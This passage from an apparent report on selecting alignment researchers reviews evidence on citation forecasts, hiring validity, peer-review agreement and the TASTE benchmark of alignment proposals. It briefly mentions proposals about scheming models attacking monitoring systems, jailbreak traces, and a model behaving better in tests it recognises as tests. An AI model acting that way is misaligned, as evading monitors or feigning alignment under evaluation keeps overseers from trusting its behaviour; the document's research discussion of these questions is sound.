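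Penner and colleagues show how large the effect can be with a simple model. Suppose that every scientist's h-index grows each year by a random amount, and that these amounts are independent and come from the same distribution for everyone. Nobody is then more promising than anybody else. The correlation between a scientist's h-index after *t* years and their h-index *d* years later is still

correlation = √(*t* / (*t* + *d*))

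A five-year forecast for someone 15 years into a career would have a correlation of 0.87 with the actual result, and a ten-year forecast for someone three years in would have a correlation of 0.48. These correlations come entirely from points already collected, so the forecasts would not help anyone choose between two scientists on the basis of their future work.

Penner and colleagues then built artificial careers out of real data. In one version, they drew each scientist's yearly gains at random from the gains of the whole group. A forecast from current h-index alone did far better on these careers than Acuna's model had done on real ones. In another version, they shuffled all the papers published in a given year among the scientists, so that everyone had the same chance of a highly cited paper, and the forecasts again looked impressive.

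The fairer test is to predict how much the h-index will increase. The model did much worse on this test, and worse still for younger scientists such as assistant professors of physics. Even the increase partly reflects old work, because papers already written keep being cited. So Penner and colleagues also divided careers into five-year periods and counted only papers published, and citations received, within each period. Success in one period had a low but real correlation with success in the next for prominent physicists, and a much smaller one for young researchers.

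In *Does the h-index have predictive power?* (2007), Jorge Hirsch, the physicist who proposed the h-index, had already distinguished ranking people by their total achievement 20 years from now, past work included, from ranking them by what they will produce from now on. He argued that a funder needs the second ranking. He found that the h-index predicted future achievement better than total citations, citations per paper or number of papers did, but that doesn't mean it predicts well for beginners.

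Beginners are also the people whose success selectors most want to forecast. Penner (2013), in *The case for caution in predicting scientists' future impact*, shows that Acuna's model is much less accurate when applied only to people within three years of their first paper, and notes that many hiring decisions happen at about that stage. A review, *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), concludes that such forecasts have almost no reliability for early-career researchers. That slightly overstates the evidence, since weak correlations remain, but it is the right warning for anyone ranking applicants by citation counts. It also agrees with the Q model's estimate that two papers reveal little about their author.

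### Interviews, work samples and ability tests

Employers can also create their own evidence by interviewing applicants or giving them work to do. For many years, the standard figures on how well such methods predict job performance came from a 1998 summary by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. They estimated a validity of 0.51 for both ability tests and structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale.

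*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined the studies behind earlier validity estimates for hiring methods and lowered most of them by 0.10 to 0.20. Structured interviews had the highest validity, at 0.42. Job knowledge tests had a validity of 0.40, work samples 0.33, ability tests 0.31 and unstructured interviews 0.19.

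The ability test shows where the difference comes from. In the studies Schmidt and Hunter relied on, test scores had an average correlation of 0.28 with supervisors' ratings. They corrred for the unreliability of those ratings, which raised the figure to 0.36, and then for range restriction, which raised it by another 42%, to 0.51. Sackett and colleagues accept the first correction but reject the second.

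Their reason is that most of these studies tested people who already had the job and had been hired by some other method. If an employer hires the top half of applicants by test score, the spread of scores among those hired is 60% of the spread among all applicants, which justifies a large correction. If the employer hires by interview instead, and interview scores correlate at 0.5 with test scores, the spread stays above 90% unless the employer hires fewer than one applicant in ten. The larger correction would be right only if the old hiring method correlated at 0.8 or more with the ability test, and Sackett and colleagues found no common method above about 0.5.

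However, employees also become more alike after they are hired, because weak ones leave and strong ones get promoted. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, object that the new ranking compares corrected figures with uncorrected ones. For example, in one set of studies, Sackett and colleagues allowed a correction that raised the validity of integrity tests from 0.35 to 0.44, but allowed none for ability tests. Bobko and colleagues also think it is a mistake to rank ability, which is a trait, against interviews, which are a method and may partly measure ability.

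Sackett's team has replied to its critics more than once. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), the team supports corrections when a study records how the employees were originally chosen, but says that studies seldom do. In *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) reply to Bobko's group that most of its complaints have nothing to do with conservative estimation. The debate continues, and Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) still defend the use of the tests in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

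Newer data support the lower figures. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) covers 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people in total, and puts the validity of ability tests for job performance at 0.22. It used the same disputed approach to range restriction, but even the raw correlation was only 0.16, compared with 0.28 in the old data. Fine (2025) compared existing customers with applicants at two large financial institutions, using one assessment tool, and found no significant difference in validity. This is consistent with range restriction having little effect on studies of people already selected, but a result about consumers and a single tool can't settle the matter for hiring. On balance, the validity of ability tests for ordinary jobs is probably nearer 0.3 than 0.5.

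Ordinary job performance is also very different from important discovery. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019) lists the outcomes psychologists have used to check ability tests: supervisors' ratings, production records, work samples, instructors' ratings and grades. A researcher who spends two years on an unfashionable problem may look bad on all five before succeeding. Tests could predict discovery either better or worse than they predict job performance. Agarwal and Gaule found that Olympiad results separated people most clearly at the level of the highest honours, so ability may matter more for great research than for ordinary work. But discovery also depends on luck and timing, which no interview can measure, so any validity would be lower.

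### What a weak predictor costs

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 places, and ten of them would turn out to be the best researchers. A programme that chose by lottery would admit an average of 0.5 of those ten. The table shows how many of the ten it would admit if it took the 50 highest scorers on each method. The calculation assumes that scores and later performance follow a bell curve. It also assumes that each method predicts research performance as well as it predicts job performance, which nobody has shown.

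| How the programme chooses | Validity | Admitted, of the best ten |
|---|---|---|
| By lot | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 1.2 |
| Ability test | 0.31 | 2.0 |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 2.1 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 2.7 |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 2.8 |
| Ability test, by the 1998 estimate | 0.51 | 3.7 |

The estimates in the dispute over range restriction therefore differ by nearly two of the ten people. Even on the more generous estimate, the programme turns away six of the ten.

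With a validity of 0.3, the average person admitted would be better than about 73% of the applicants. That is a good result for a programme that wants 50 competent researchers, but a poor one if most of the value comes from a few people, because the programme has rejected eight of the ten. It will probably never find out, since the people it admitted will do reasonably well and its own records won't show whom it missed.

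Adding places lets the programme admit more of the ten, but the number rises slowly. To admit five, it would need about 210 places with a validity of 0.3, or about 90 with a validity of 0.5. To admit nine, it would need about 670 places at the lower validity, or about 420 at the higher. No programme can offer that many full fellowships, but one might manage 210 short trials.

Adding a second signal also helps. In past studies, structured interviews and ability tests correlated at about 0.30, so each provides information that the other lacks. The best combination of the two would have a validity of about 0.46 and admit 3.2 of the ten, compared with 2.8 for the interview alone.

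The field can find more of its best people if programmes select on different signals. If every programme uses the same coding test, a good candidate who fails it is rejected everywhere. Suppose three programmes with 50 places each choose from the same 1,000 people, each using a signal with a validity of 0.3. If they share one test and admit its top 150 scorers, they get about four of the best ten people. If they use different signals whose errors are unrelated, about 4.7 of the best ten get at least one offer, even though fewer than 150 people get offers.

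### Which signals bear on the choice of problem

Olympiad competitors never have to decide which problems are worth solving. Agarwal and Gaule point out that contest problems are known to have a solution, which competitors must find within a few hours without books or colleagues. *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and "Genius"* quotes the mathematician Goro Shimura, who taught at a cram school and avoided such problems because they were artificial and needed clever tricks. He thought young people serious about mathematics would "lose nothing by ignoring" the contests.

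If so, it is odd that contest scores predict Fields Medals, which mathematicians award for solving problems that matter. One explanation is that many of the important problems in mathematics are already famous. Grigori Perelman, an IMO gold medalist, proved the Poincaré conjecture, a century-old problem that nobody needed unusual taste to recognize as important. Alignment researchers have no comparable list of agreed problems, so great problem-solving ability may help them less. This explanation is incomplete, because IMO alumni also won 11 prizes outside mathematics, more than alumni of the physics or informatics Olympiads won in all fields. Ability of this kind clearly carries over to other sciences, but the prize records don't show whether it helped those winners find their problems or only solve them.

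Because an examiner sets the questions, ability tests and course grades are evidence only that someone can carry out research once the problem is chosen. Job knowledge tests come somewhat closer to measuring taste, since Nanda counts knowing what others have tried, and why it failed, as part of it. But a person can know a field thoroughly and still spend years on a hopeless approach.

Citations to an early paper do not show who chose its problem, but an interviewer can ask the applicant. A structured interview could ask every applicant the same questions about a project they started, the alternatives they turned down and what would have made them stop. Structured interviews have an average validity of 0.42, but that figure comes from interviews for ordinary jobs, so it does not show how well these questions would work.

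Work samples are the most adaptable of these methods because the employer chooses the task. Most give the applicant a fixed task and so measure execution, but an employer could instead ask for three possible projects and a reason for preferring one. The employer would have to score the answers years before anyone knows which project would have succeeded, so the only scores available are other researchers' opinions. If two experienced judges would rank the same three projects differently, the applicant's score depends mainly on who marks it.

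## How far experts agree on which research proposals are good

The TASTE study provides the most direct evidence on whether alignment researchers would rank the same projects differently. Baig and colleagues recruited ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience from MATS and from Constellation, an independent AI safety research centre. When given 135 short proposals to judge, the researchers at first agreed barely more often than chance.

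### How TASTE measured agreement

Baig and colleagues started with 93 real proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for Anthropic's four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 read them and worked out questions that might have prompted them. One question was how to anticipate a scheming model's attacks on weaknesses the developers had never tested for. Claude then wrote many new proposals to answer the questions, and several rounds of filtering left three for each of 45 questions. One proposal on scheming was to measure whether a model attacks a monitoring system more successfully after seeing the system's side effects, such as delays.

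Four researchers judged each set of three proposals, with about 18 minutes per set. They gave every proposal an overall score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time alignment researcher) and reported weak, medium or strong confidence. Each researcher then discussed the set with one partner for about 12 minutes and could revise the scores. Partners who have just talked tend to agree, so the study compared each researcher only with the two people in the other pair.

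| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Only the strongly confident judgements after discussion agreed clearly more often than chance, and they made up fewer than one in five comparisons. More than half of them came from one researcher, and three of the ten researchers contributed none. These judgements agreed 68% of the time, but with so few comparisons the true rate could plausibly be between about 56% and 80%, and the rise from 59% could easily be luck.

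Baig and colleagues do have some evidence that the conversations helped. When they instead averaged the two partners' original scores, agreement with the other pair was 57%, so the revised scores seem to reflect more than averaging. But that comparison is also small.

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion, and they used each proposal in at most ten pairs. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. For the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, they estimate 83% agreement.

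The 77% agreement rate therefore applies to unusually clear-cut cases. It also depends heavily on a few people and proposals. One researcher supplied about 40% of the answers, and four proposals appear in ten pairs each. Agreement falls to about 70% on the 52 pairs that include none of those four.

### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The most common cause, at 23%, was that researchers had different empirical expectations, such as whether a technique would still work in new situations. In another 21%, they weighted importance, tractability (how feasible a project is) and novelty differently. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. Confusing text caused 6% of the disagreements, and uncertainty about how well a proposal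 had to answer its question caused 5%.

More careful reading, clearer instructions or a literature search might therefore settle over a third of the disagreements. The 44% that came from expectations and priorities are harder to settle because they are differences in taste. In one discussion about jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), a researcher preferred a simple project that checked whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces. Her partner thought the idea was too obvious and preferred a less familiar one. Each understood the other's reasons, but neither changed their first choice.

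The benchmark's answers also hint at what these researchers valued. Five AI models rated the proposals in each pair, and the researchers' preferences correlated at roughly 0.4 with the models' ratings of novelty, about −0.4 with their ratings of tractability, and only 0.07 to 0.23 with their ratings of importance. The models may judge importance badly, but the researchers may also have rewarded originality more than they realised, even though an original project can be useless for safety.

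### How AI models scored

Baig and colleagues tested 19 AI models on the 92 pairs. The best, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. Kimi K3 scored 59%, Grok 4.5 58% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. Each figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so the ranking means little. General ability did not help much, since Haiku 4.5, a small and older model, scored 56% and the far more capable Opus 5 scored 51%.

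Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. Baig and colleagues report that it scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right. In those 18, both proposals answered the same question, and models tended to choose the one that answered it more directly, even though they had been told to ignore this. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points.

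A low score on TASTE means that a model disagrees with a few researchers, especially the one who supplied 40% of the answers. It would show poor taste only if those researchers were right, so other tests of models as judges use later outcomes such as citations.

### Were the proposals too alike?

Some of the disagreement may come from how similar the proposals were. The filtering favoured proposals that resembled the human-written originals, and 72% of the researchers' overall scores were a 2 or a 3.

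However, more varied proposals did not raise agreement in a side experiment. Baig and colleagues had researchers compare model-written proposals with paraphrased human ones, and agreement was again around 50%. The researchers did not discuss the proposals or report their confidence, and both kinds of proposal had been made similar in style, which may have hidden real differences.

They also entered two model-written proposals in the real selection for Anthropic's fellowship in December 2025, without telling the selectors. Nobody noticed that a model had written them. One came 37th out of 74 and the other last. The researchers attribute the middle ranking partly to the model's ability and partly to how little people can tell from a proposal in 30 minutes or less.

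### Grant reviewers do not agree much either

Experts also disagree in other fields, which have far more data. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The reviewers showed no agreement about quality in their scores or written comments. The result depended more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) quotes one of the researchers, who explained that individual reviewers were consistent but each had a different way of turning a number of weaknesses into a score.

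The same team also studied how discussion affects agreement between reviewers. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) report results from four mock panels, measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before discussion, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. Afterwards, it was 0.67 within each panel but −0.05 between panels. Each panel had settled on a view that a different panel would not have reached. So when a fellowship's selectors leave a meeting in agreement, that isn't a sign that they chose well.

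Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, used a much larger sample of 412 reviewers and 48 NIH applications, with about 26 reviewers for each. They estimate that the average score of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.2, and that it takes 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. Reviewers agreed least on significance, the part of the score closest to choice of problem, and it would take 17 to 21 of them to reach 0.5 there.

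The reviewers agreed most when rating the investigator. Forscher and colleagues suspect this is because the reviewers were counting publications and past grants, which gives the same result whoever does it. Counting makes the scores more reliable but not necessarily better. A panel judging a newcomer's taste might therefore do better to score the ideas before seeing the CV.

These NIH studies share a weakness with TASTE. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* notes that the NIH eventually funded every application in Pier's study, some immediately and others after revision. Forscher's sample had the same limitation. If a single reviewer's score has a reliability of 0.25 across all applications, that reliability falls to about 0.08 in a study whose applications have half the usual spread in quality, even though the reviewers are just as good.

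Studies of wider ranges of applications find more agreement. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found average reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65. They also cite earlier estimates that put a single reviewer's reliability between 0.17 and 0.37. At those levels, a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.75. Reviewers who habitually disagreed with others accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so replacing them would barely reduce it. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members.

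Some studies report much higher agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* describes very high agreement among reviewers of European Union research fellowships and grants, even before they discussed the proposals. It suggests that the proposals' high quality may partly explain this. If so, the reviewers may have given nearly every proposal a high score, which would not help a funder choose between them.

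### Repeating a conference's decisions

Machine learning offers a comparison closer to alignment. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field, had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2021 the committees reached different decisions on 23% of 882 papers. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35% disagreement. About half the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other, much the same as in 2014.

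The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One picked 29 for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Their agreement on these picks was 8% better than chance, compared with 35% for ordinary acceptance decisions. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions. An alignment programme that admits one applicant in 20 faces the same difficulty.

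Reviewers agree more often on which proposals are weak than on which are strong. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of grant reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81% to 82% of the weaker applications, but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Some of this gap could arise by chance, since two reviewers who reject most applications at random will agree mostly on rejections. But the pattern still suggests that ratings are more useful for removing weak ideas than for finding the best ones.

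These studies use different measures, but it is possible to put them on one scale. If scores follow a bell curve and two judges' scores have a correlation of *r*, the chance that both prefer the same one of two random proposals is

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

The table uses this formula to compare single judges. The NeurIPS row assumes three reviewers per committee, because the study reports only the correlation between the committees' average scores, which was 0.59.

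| What the judges rated | Correlation between two judges | Chance that they prefer the same one |
|---|---|---|
| NIH applications, all eventually funded (Forscher and colleagues) | 0.08 | 52% |
| Alignment proposals before discussion (Baig and colleagues) | 0.09 | 53% |
| Grant applications in earlier studies (Hesselberg and colleagues) | 0.17 to 0.37 | 55% to 62% |
| NeurIPS papers in 2021 (Beygelzimer and colleagues) | about 0.3 | about 60% |

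Alignment researchers therefore agree about as often as medical researchers do when both judge proposals from a narrow range of quality. With more varied proposals, they might agree 55% to 60% of the time. Finished papers are not much easier to judge than proposals, even though reviewers can see the results.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Judges can agree and still be wrong. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who ran the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, give the example of committees that accept papers based on how many references they contain. These committees would make the same decisions every time, but the decisions would be worthless. The two researchers prefer inconsistent errors to consistent ones, because a good paper of an unpopular kind then has some chance of being accepted.

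They tested the accuracy of reviewers' quality scores by looking up the papers' citations seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, the scores had a correlation of only 0.05 with citations (on a logarithmic scale). Among 680 rejected papers that they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. The correlation for accepted papers is low partly because they all had fairly high scores, which is another case of range restriction. Citations also miss much of what makes research good.

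Answers to two other questions on the review form correlated more strongly with later citations than the quality score did. For accepted papers, the correlation was 0.16 for whether reviewers thought the paper might have a major impact, and 0.25 for their confidence in their own reviews. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers felt more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers then found easier to use. Confidence may therefore depend on the writing as well as the judge, so a programme that trusts confident ratings could favour applicants who write well.

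Studies of NIH grants seem at first to disagree about how accurately reviewers' scores predict success. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 funded grants and found that better scores predicted more successful research. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a grant whose score was one standard deviation worse typically led to 14% fewer patents, 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact papers. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the top 20 percentiles and found that scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. When they compared a grant with above-average citations to one with below-average citations, the more cited grant had the better score only 54% of the time.

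The two results are compatible. Li and Agha included grants with poor scores that the NIH would be unlikely to fund today, and reviewers can tell those from strong ones. Fang and colleagues looked only at the range of scores where the NIH now makes most of its difficult decisions, and in that range scores are of little use for judging any particular grant.

Even there, the scores are more useful than "1% of the variation" suggests. In Fang's data, each percentile point of improvement went with about 9.6 more citations, so ten points would mean about 96 more. A typical grant received about 128. The scores explain so little of the variation because citation counts differ enormously for other reasons. They could still help a funder that cares about the average result of thousands of grants, but they would be almost no help in choosing between two applicants. Some of the 96-citation difference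 may be spurious, since citations per paper rose over the period while the NIH became more selective. Neither study can show what the rejected applicants would have achieved.

### Rating ideas before and after someone tries them

Citations arrive years later and depend on much besides the original idea. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested expert ratings more directly by paying 43 researchers to carry out 43 already-rated ideas for new ways of prompting language models. People had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Each researcher chose a topic, was randomly assigned an idea on it, spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

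Before anyone did the experiments, the experts gave the AI's ideas an average overall score of 5.4 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.6. Afterwards, the AI's ideas averaged 3.4 and the human ideas 4.0. That difference could be chance, but the AI's ideas clearly fell further. Their effectiveness score dropped from 6.0 to 4.1, while the score for the human ideas stayed at 4.8. The first group of experts had shared a mistake, so averaging more of their opinions would not have corrected it.

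The early ratings also did not predict which ideas of each kind would do best. Overall scores before and after the experiment had a correlation of 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. With 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas, these figures are very uncertain, and the true correlation for human ideas could be as high as 0.5. Unreliable ratings at both stages would also make any real relationship look weaker, as would differences in skill between the researchers who carried out the ideas. Experts may therefore have some ability to predict which ideas will do well, but the study provides no evidence that they have much.

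The written reviews help explain what went wrong. At the first stage, reviewers often assumed the method would work and judged how exciting that would be. One said the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and that success would make a solid paper. After seeing the results, reviewers noticed missing comparisons with simpler methods, high computing costs and gains too small to matter. One reviewer had been excited by the plan, in an AI idea, to have native speakers of many languages judge a model's answers. The researcher who carried out the idea replaced the speakers with an AI judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human checking. Excluding the six AI ideas that lost a human evaluation in this way did not change the main result.

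This test of foresight is fairly easy compared with judging alignment proposals. Si and colleagues' expert raters had to guess whether a prompting method would beat existing ones within three months, which experiments could largely settle. A rater of alignment proposals also has to guess whether a successful result would make future AI systems safer. The study mostly tests tactical taste, and its results give little reason to expect the raters to do better on strategic taste.

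### What ratings can show about a person's taste

One judge's rating of one idea is very weak evidence about the person who proposed it. The rating depends on the judge's own taste, how carefully the judge read the proposal, and whether the idea was typical of the applicant. A mentor's rating of a fellow's ideas has the same problems, though the mentor sees more ideas.

Extra ratings make an assessment of an applicant more reliable, but they help more when they are spread over several of the applicant's ideas than when they all go to one. Suppose that 20% of the variation in a single rating reflects the quality of the idea, and that half of this comes from lasting differences between applicants. If six judges rate one idea from each applicant, the average rating measures the applicant with a reliability of 0.30. If each applicant submits six ideas and a different judge rates each one, the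 reliability rises to 0.40 with the same number of ratings. With one idea per applicant, it could never exceed 0.50, however many judges took part.

Discussion is most useful for correcting misreadings and helping judges learn about earlier work. To avoid mistaking a group's consensus for the truth, a programme could have judges record their scores before they talk, then compare their revised scores with those of a second group that took no part in the discussion. If the two groups still disagree, the decision is close to chance, and the programme might choose between the applicants by lot or give both a short trial.

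Confidence reports are harder to use in selecting applicants than in building a benchmark. Baig and colleagues could discard the judgements that nobody felt sure about, but a programme has to decide on every applicant. The programme could send uncertain cases to more judges. It would also need to check whether confidence means the same thing from each judge, since some people report high confidence in nearly every judgement.

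None of these steps corrects a mistake that all the judges share, such as the early enthusiasm for the AI's ideas in Si and colleagues' study. Finding such mistakes requires carrying out a sample of the proposals, including some that the judges disliked. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, 43 projects and their reviews cost roughly $120,000 plus computing. A funder could do the same with alignment proposals and learn which judges and applicants are good at predicting what a few months of work will find.

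## Learning to judge problems when results come slowly

Researchers who judge proposals poorly today might still improve with practice. Chess masters and experienced nurses develop strikingly accurate intuitions, while equally experienced stockbrokers generally don't. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) explains this difference in a way that gives much more reason to hope practice will improve tactical taste than strategic taste.

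### When intuition becomes skill

The two psychologists came to the question from opposite sides. Gary Klein had studied firefighting commanders, who seldom compared options. They usually thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if they saw no problem. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, including his own. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. The training school's results showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

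Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. Both accept Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, in which something in a situation matches a pattern in the expert's memory and the expert recalls the answer. This can produce real skill only if the environment has cues that reliably predict what happens next, and the learner has long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

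Nurses who care for newborn babies often have both. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases in detail and compiled a list of signs. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of what doctors look for in adults. The researchers then built a training course for new nurses around the list.

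Experience doesn't help where there are no regular cues to learn. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts, whose long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. But people can learn from uncertain cues. A good poker player loses many hands and can still learn which bets pay off on average.

Feedback can also be quick but misleading. One doctor in the early twentieth century often sensed which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself. Kahneman and Klein use Robin Hogarth's term "wicked" for environments where people learn false lessons like this.

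People can't tell whether an intuition comes from skill by how confident they feel. Kahneman and Klein write that confidence depends largely on how well the evidence fits together, and weak evidence fits together very well when it is redundant. People are also rarely skilled at every part of their job. Auditors may be expert at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud. A 1992 review by James Shanteau found expertise among physicists and mathematicians, but poor performance among college admissions officers and personnel selectors. An excellent researcher who joins a selection panel is therefore taking on work that experienced selectors do badly.

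### Applying the conditions to research taste

Tactical taste meets both conditions reasonably well. Models behave in fairly regular ways, and someone who runs three small experiments a week gets about 150 results a year. But a bug or a weak comparison can make a bad idea look good, so researchers who check for these problems should learn faster than those who only run more experiments.

Strategic taste has some plausible cues, such as whether a simple method already solves the problem. *Common Advice 3: Asking Why One More Time* suggests investigating the questions whose answers could change your main conclusion. But it describes a sense of which questions matter as a much harder skill, and has no great advice for developing it. Nobody has shown that any of these cues predicts which alignment research will reduce risk, because nobody can yet measure the reduction. The field also changes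 quickly, so a cue that worked for 2023 models may be useless now.

Feedback on strategic taste is worse still. A researcher who learns the outcome of two choices of direction a year gets only six lessons in three years, and each outcome also depends on luck, timing and execution. Chess masters, by comparison, are thought to need about 10,000 hours of practice. The physics careers described earlier are consistent with slow learning, since physicists did not write more successful papers as they gained experience.

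The environment may also be wicked, meaning that its feedback teaches the wrong lessons. When a famous researcher calls a direction promising, students join it and cite that researcher in their papers. The prediction then seems to have come true, even if the work doesn't help with safety. Kahneman and Klein also warn that people who succeed by luck in an unpredictable environment tend to develop an illusion of skill. Someone whose first project happened to succeed is at particular risk.

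In such environments, simple statistical rules often do better than experts. Kahneman and Klein describe a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in psychology and medicine. The rules were more accurate in 63 and the experts in eight, with no difference in the other 65. Rules do well largely because they treat similar cases more consistently than people do. A researcher could get some of this advantage by asking the same few questions about every idea before turning to intuition. But alignment doesn't have the many similar past projects with measured outcomes needed to build a proper statistical rule.

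### Does skill at quick experiments carry over?

Alignment programmes often recruit people who excelled in mathematics, physics or software. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) argues that success in those fields is weak evidence of ability in alignment.

Yudkowsky argues that paying brilliant outsiders $5 million each would not buy great alignment work, because neither they nor their funders could tell good work from bad. Talent is easy to confirm in a field with tight feedback, where anyone can soon see which results are good, but someone who thrives on that feedback may not do as well without it. He says recognised geniuses also chose fields where others would notice their talent, even if humanity needed them more elsewhere. He thinks alignment requires a rare ability to notice fatal problems without being told about them, which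 most geniuses probably lack. He concedes that very talented people who are still in their twenties, interested and well read have a better chance than a random person.

He also writes that alignment lacks good feedback partly because the field has no "recognition function" that would identify real progress if it happened. *AGI Ruin*, in the revised edition from MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, adds that many problems of superhuman systems will not appear naturally in weaker ones, and that a serious enough mistake with a powerful system would leave nobody to learn from it. In most fields, optimistic beginners become wary veterans as their ideas fail, but Yudkowsky thinks the first big failure in alignment could kill everyone before the field has any veterans.

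Nanda is more optimistic about learning by doing. He compares a new researcher's intuition to an untrained neural network, which starts out bad and needs a lot of varied data. He advises beginners in interpretability to spend a few weeks on projects of one to five days, then move to sprints of one or two weeks. After each sprint, he recommends reviewing the work and changing topic unless it is going very well. Someone who reconsiders their direction every two weeks makes that choice about 25 times a year instead of two or three.

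In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, similarly advises reducing uncertainty as fast as possible, for example by sending one message to a chatbot before launching a large training run. He thinks most people can become good at the skills he lists within 6 to 18 months of deliberate practice.

The alignment researcher Lawrence Chan spent months on a project that relied on Bayesian neural networks, because eminent professors had published impressive results with them. The project failed. A colleague later found that many of these algorithms, including the one Chan had used, often failed on toy problems with only four dimensions. Chan thinks that trying toy problems first would have saved a lot of effort.

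These three disagree with Yudkowsky less than they seem to. Perez treats choosing a project as a separate matter and leaves it out of his advice. Nanda expects strategic taste to develop slowly and warns that taste from other fields often transfers badly, which is close to Yudkowsky's point. The three still disagree with him about whether practice at small decisions improves large ones, and whether researchers can learn much about dangerous future models from experiments on present ones.

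Nanda thinks good research judgement is fairly general, so improving at one kind of decision helps with the others. This is plausible, because many bad strategic choices rest on false beliefs that a quick experiment could correct. Chan, for example, would probably have chosen another project after seeing the algorithms fail. But the auditors who handle invoices well and miss fraud are a reason to doubt that skill carries over in this way. A reader of Perez's post also argues that in deep learning, failing to make one idea work often teaches little that applies to the next.

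Yudkowsky accepts that researchers can study a dangerous behaviour expected in future models by deliberately producing it in a weak system. This helps only if they foresee the right problems, reproduce them faithfully and find solutions that still work on much more capable systems. His main example of a problem that may not arise naturally in safe systems is an AI that changes its behaviour to look more aligned than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved well in tests that it recognised as tests, may have shown an early form of this. If so, researchers can already study at least one problem on the list, which supports Nanda's view. But Yudkowsky guesses that around half of the problems would appear only after this one.

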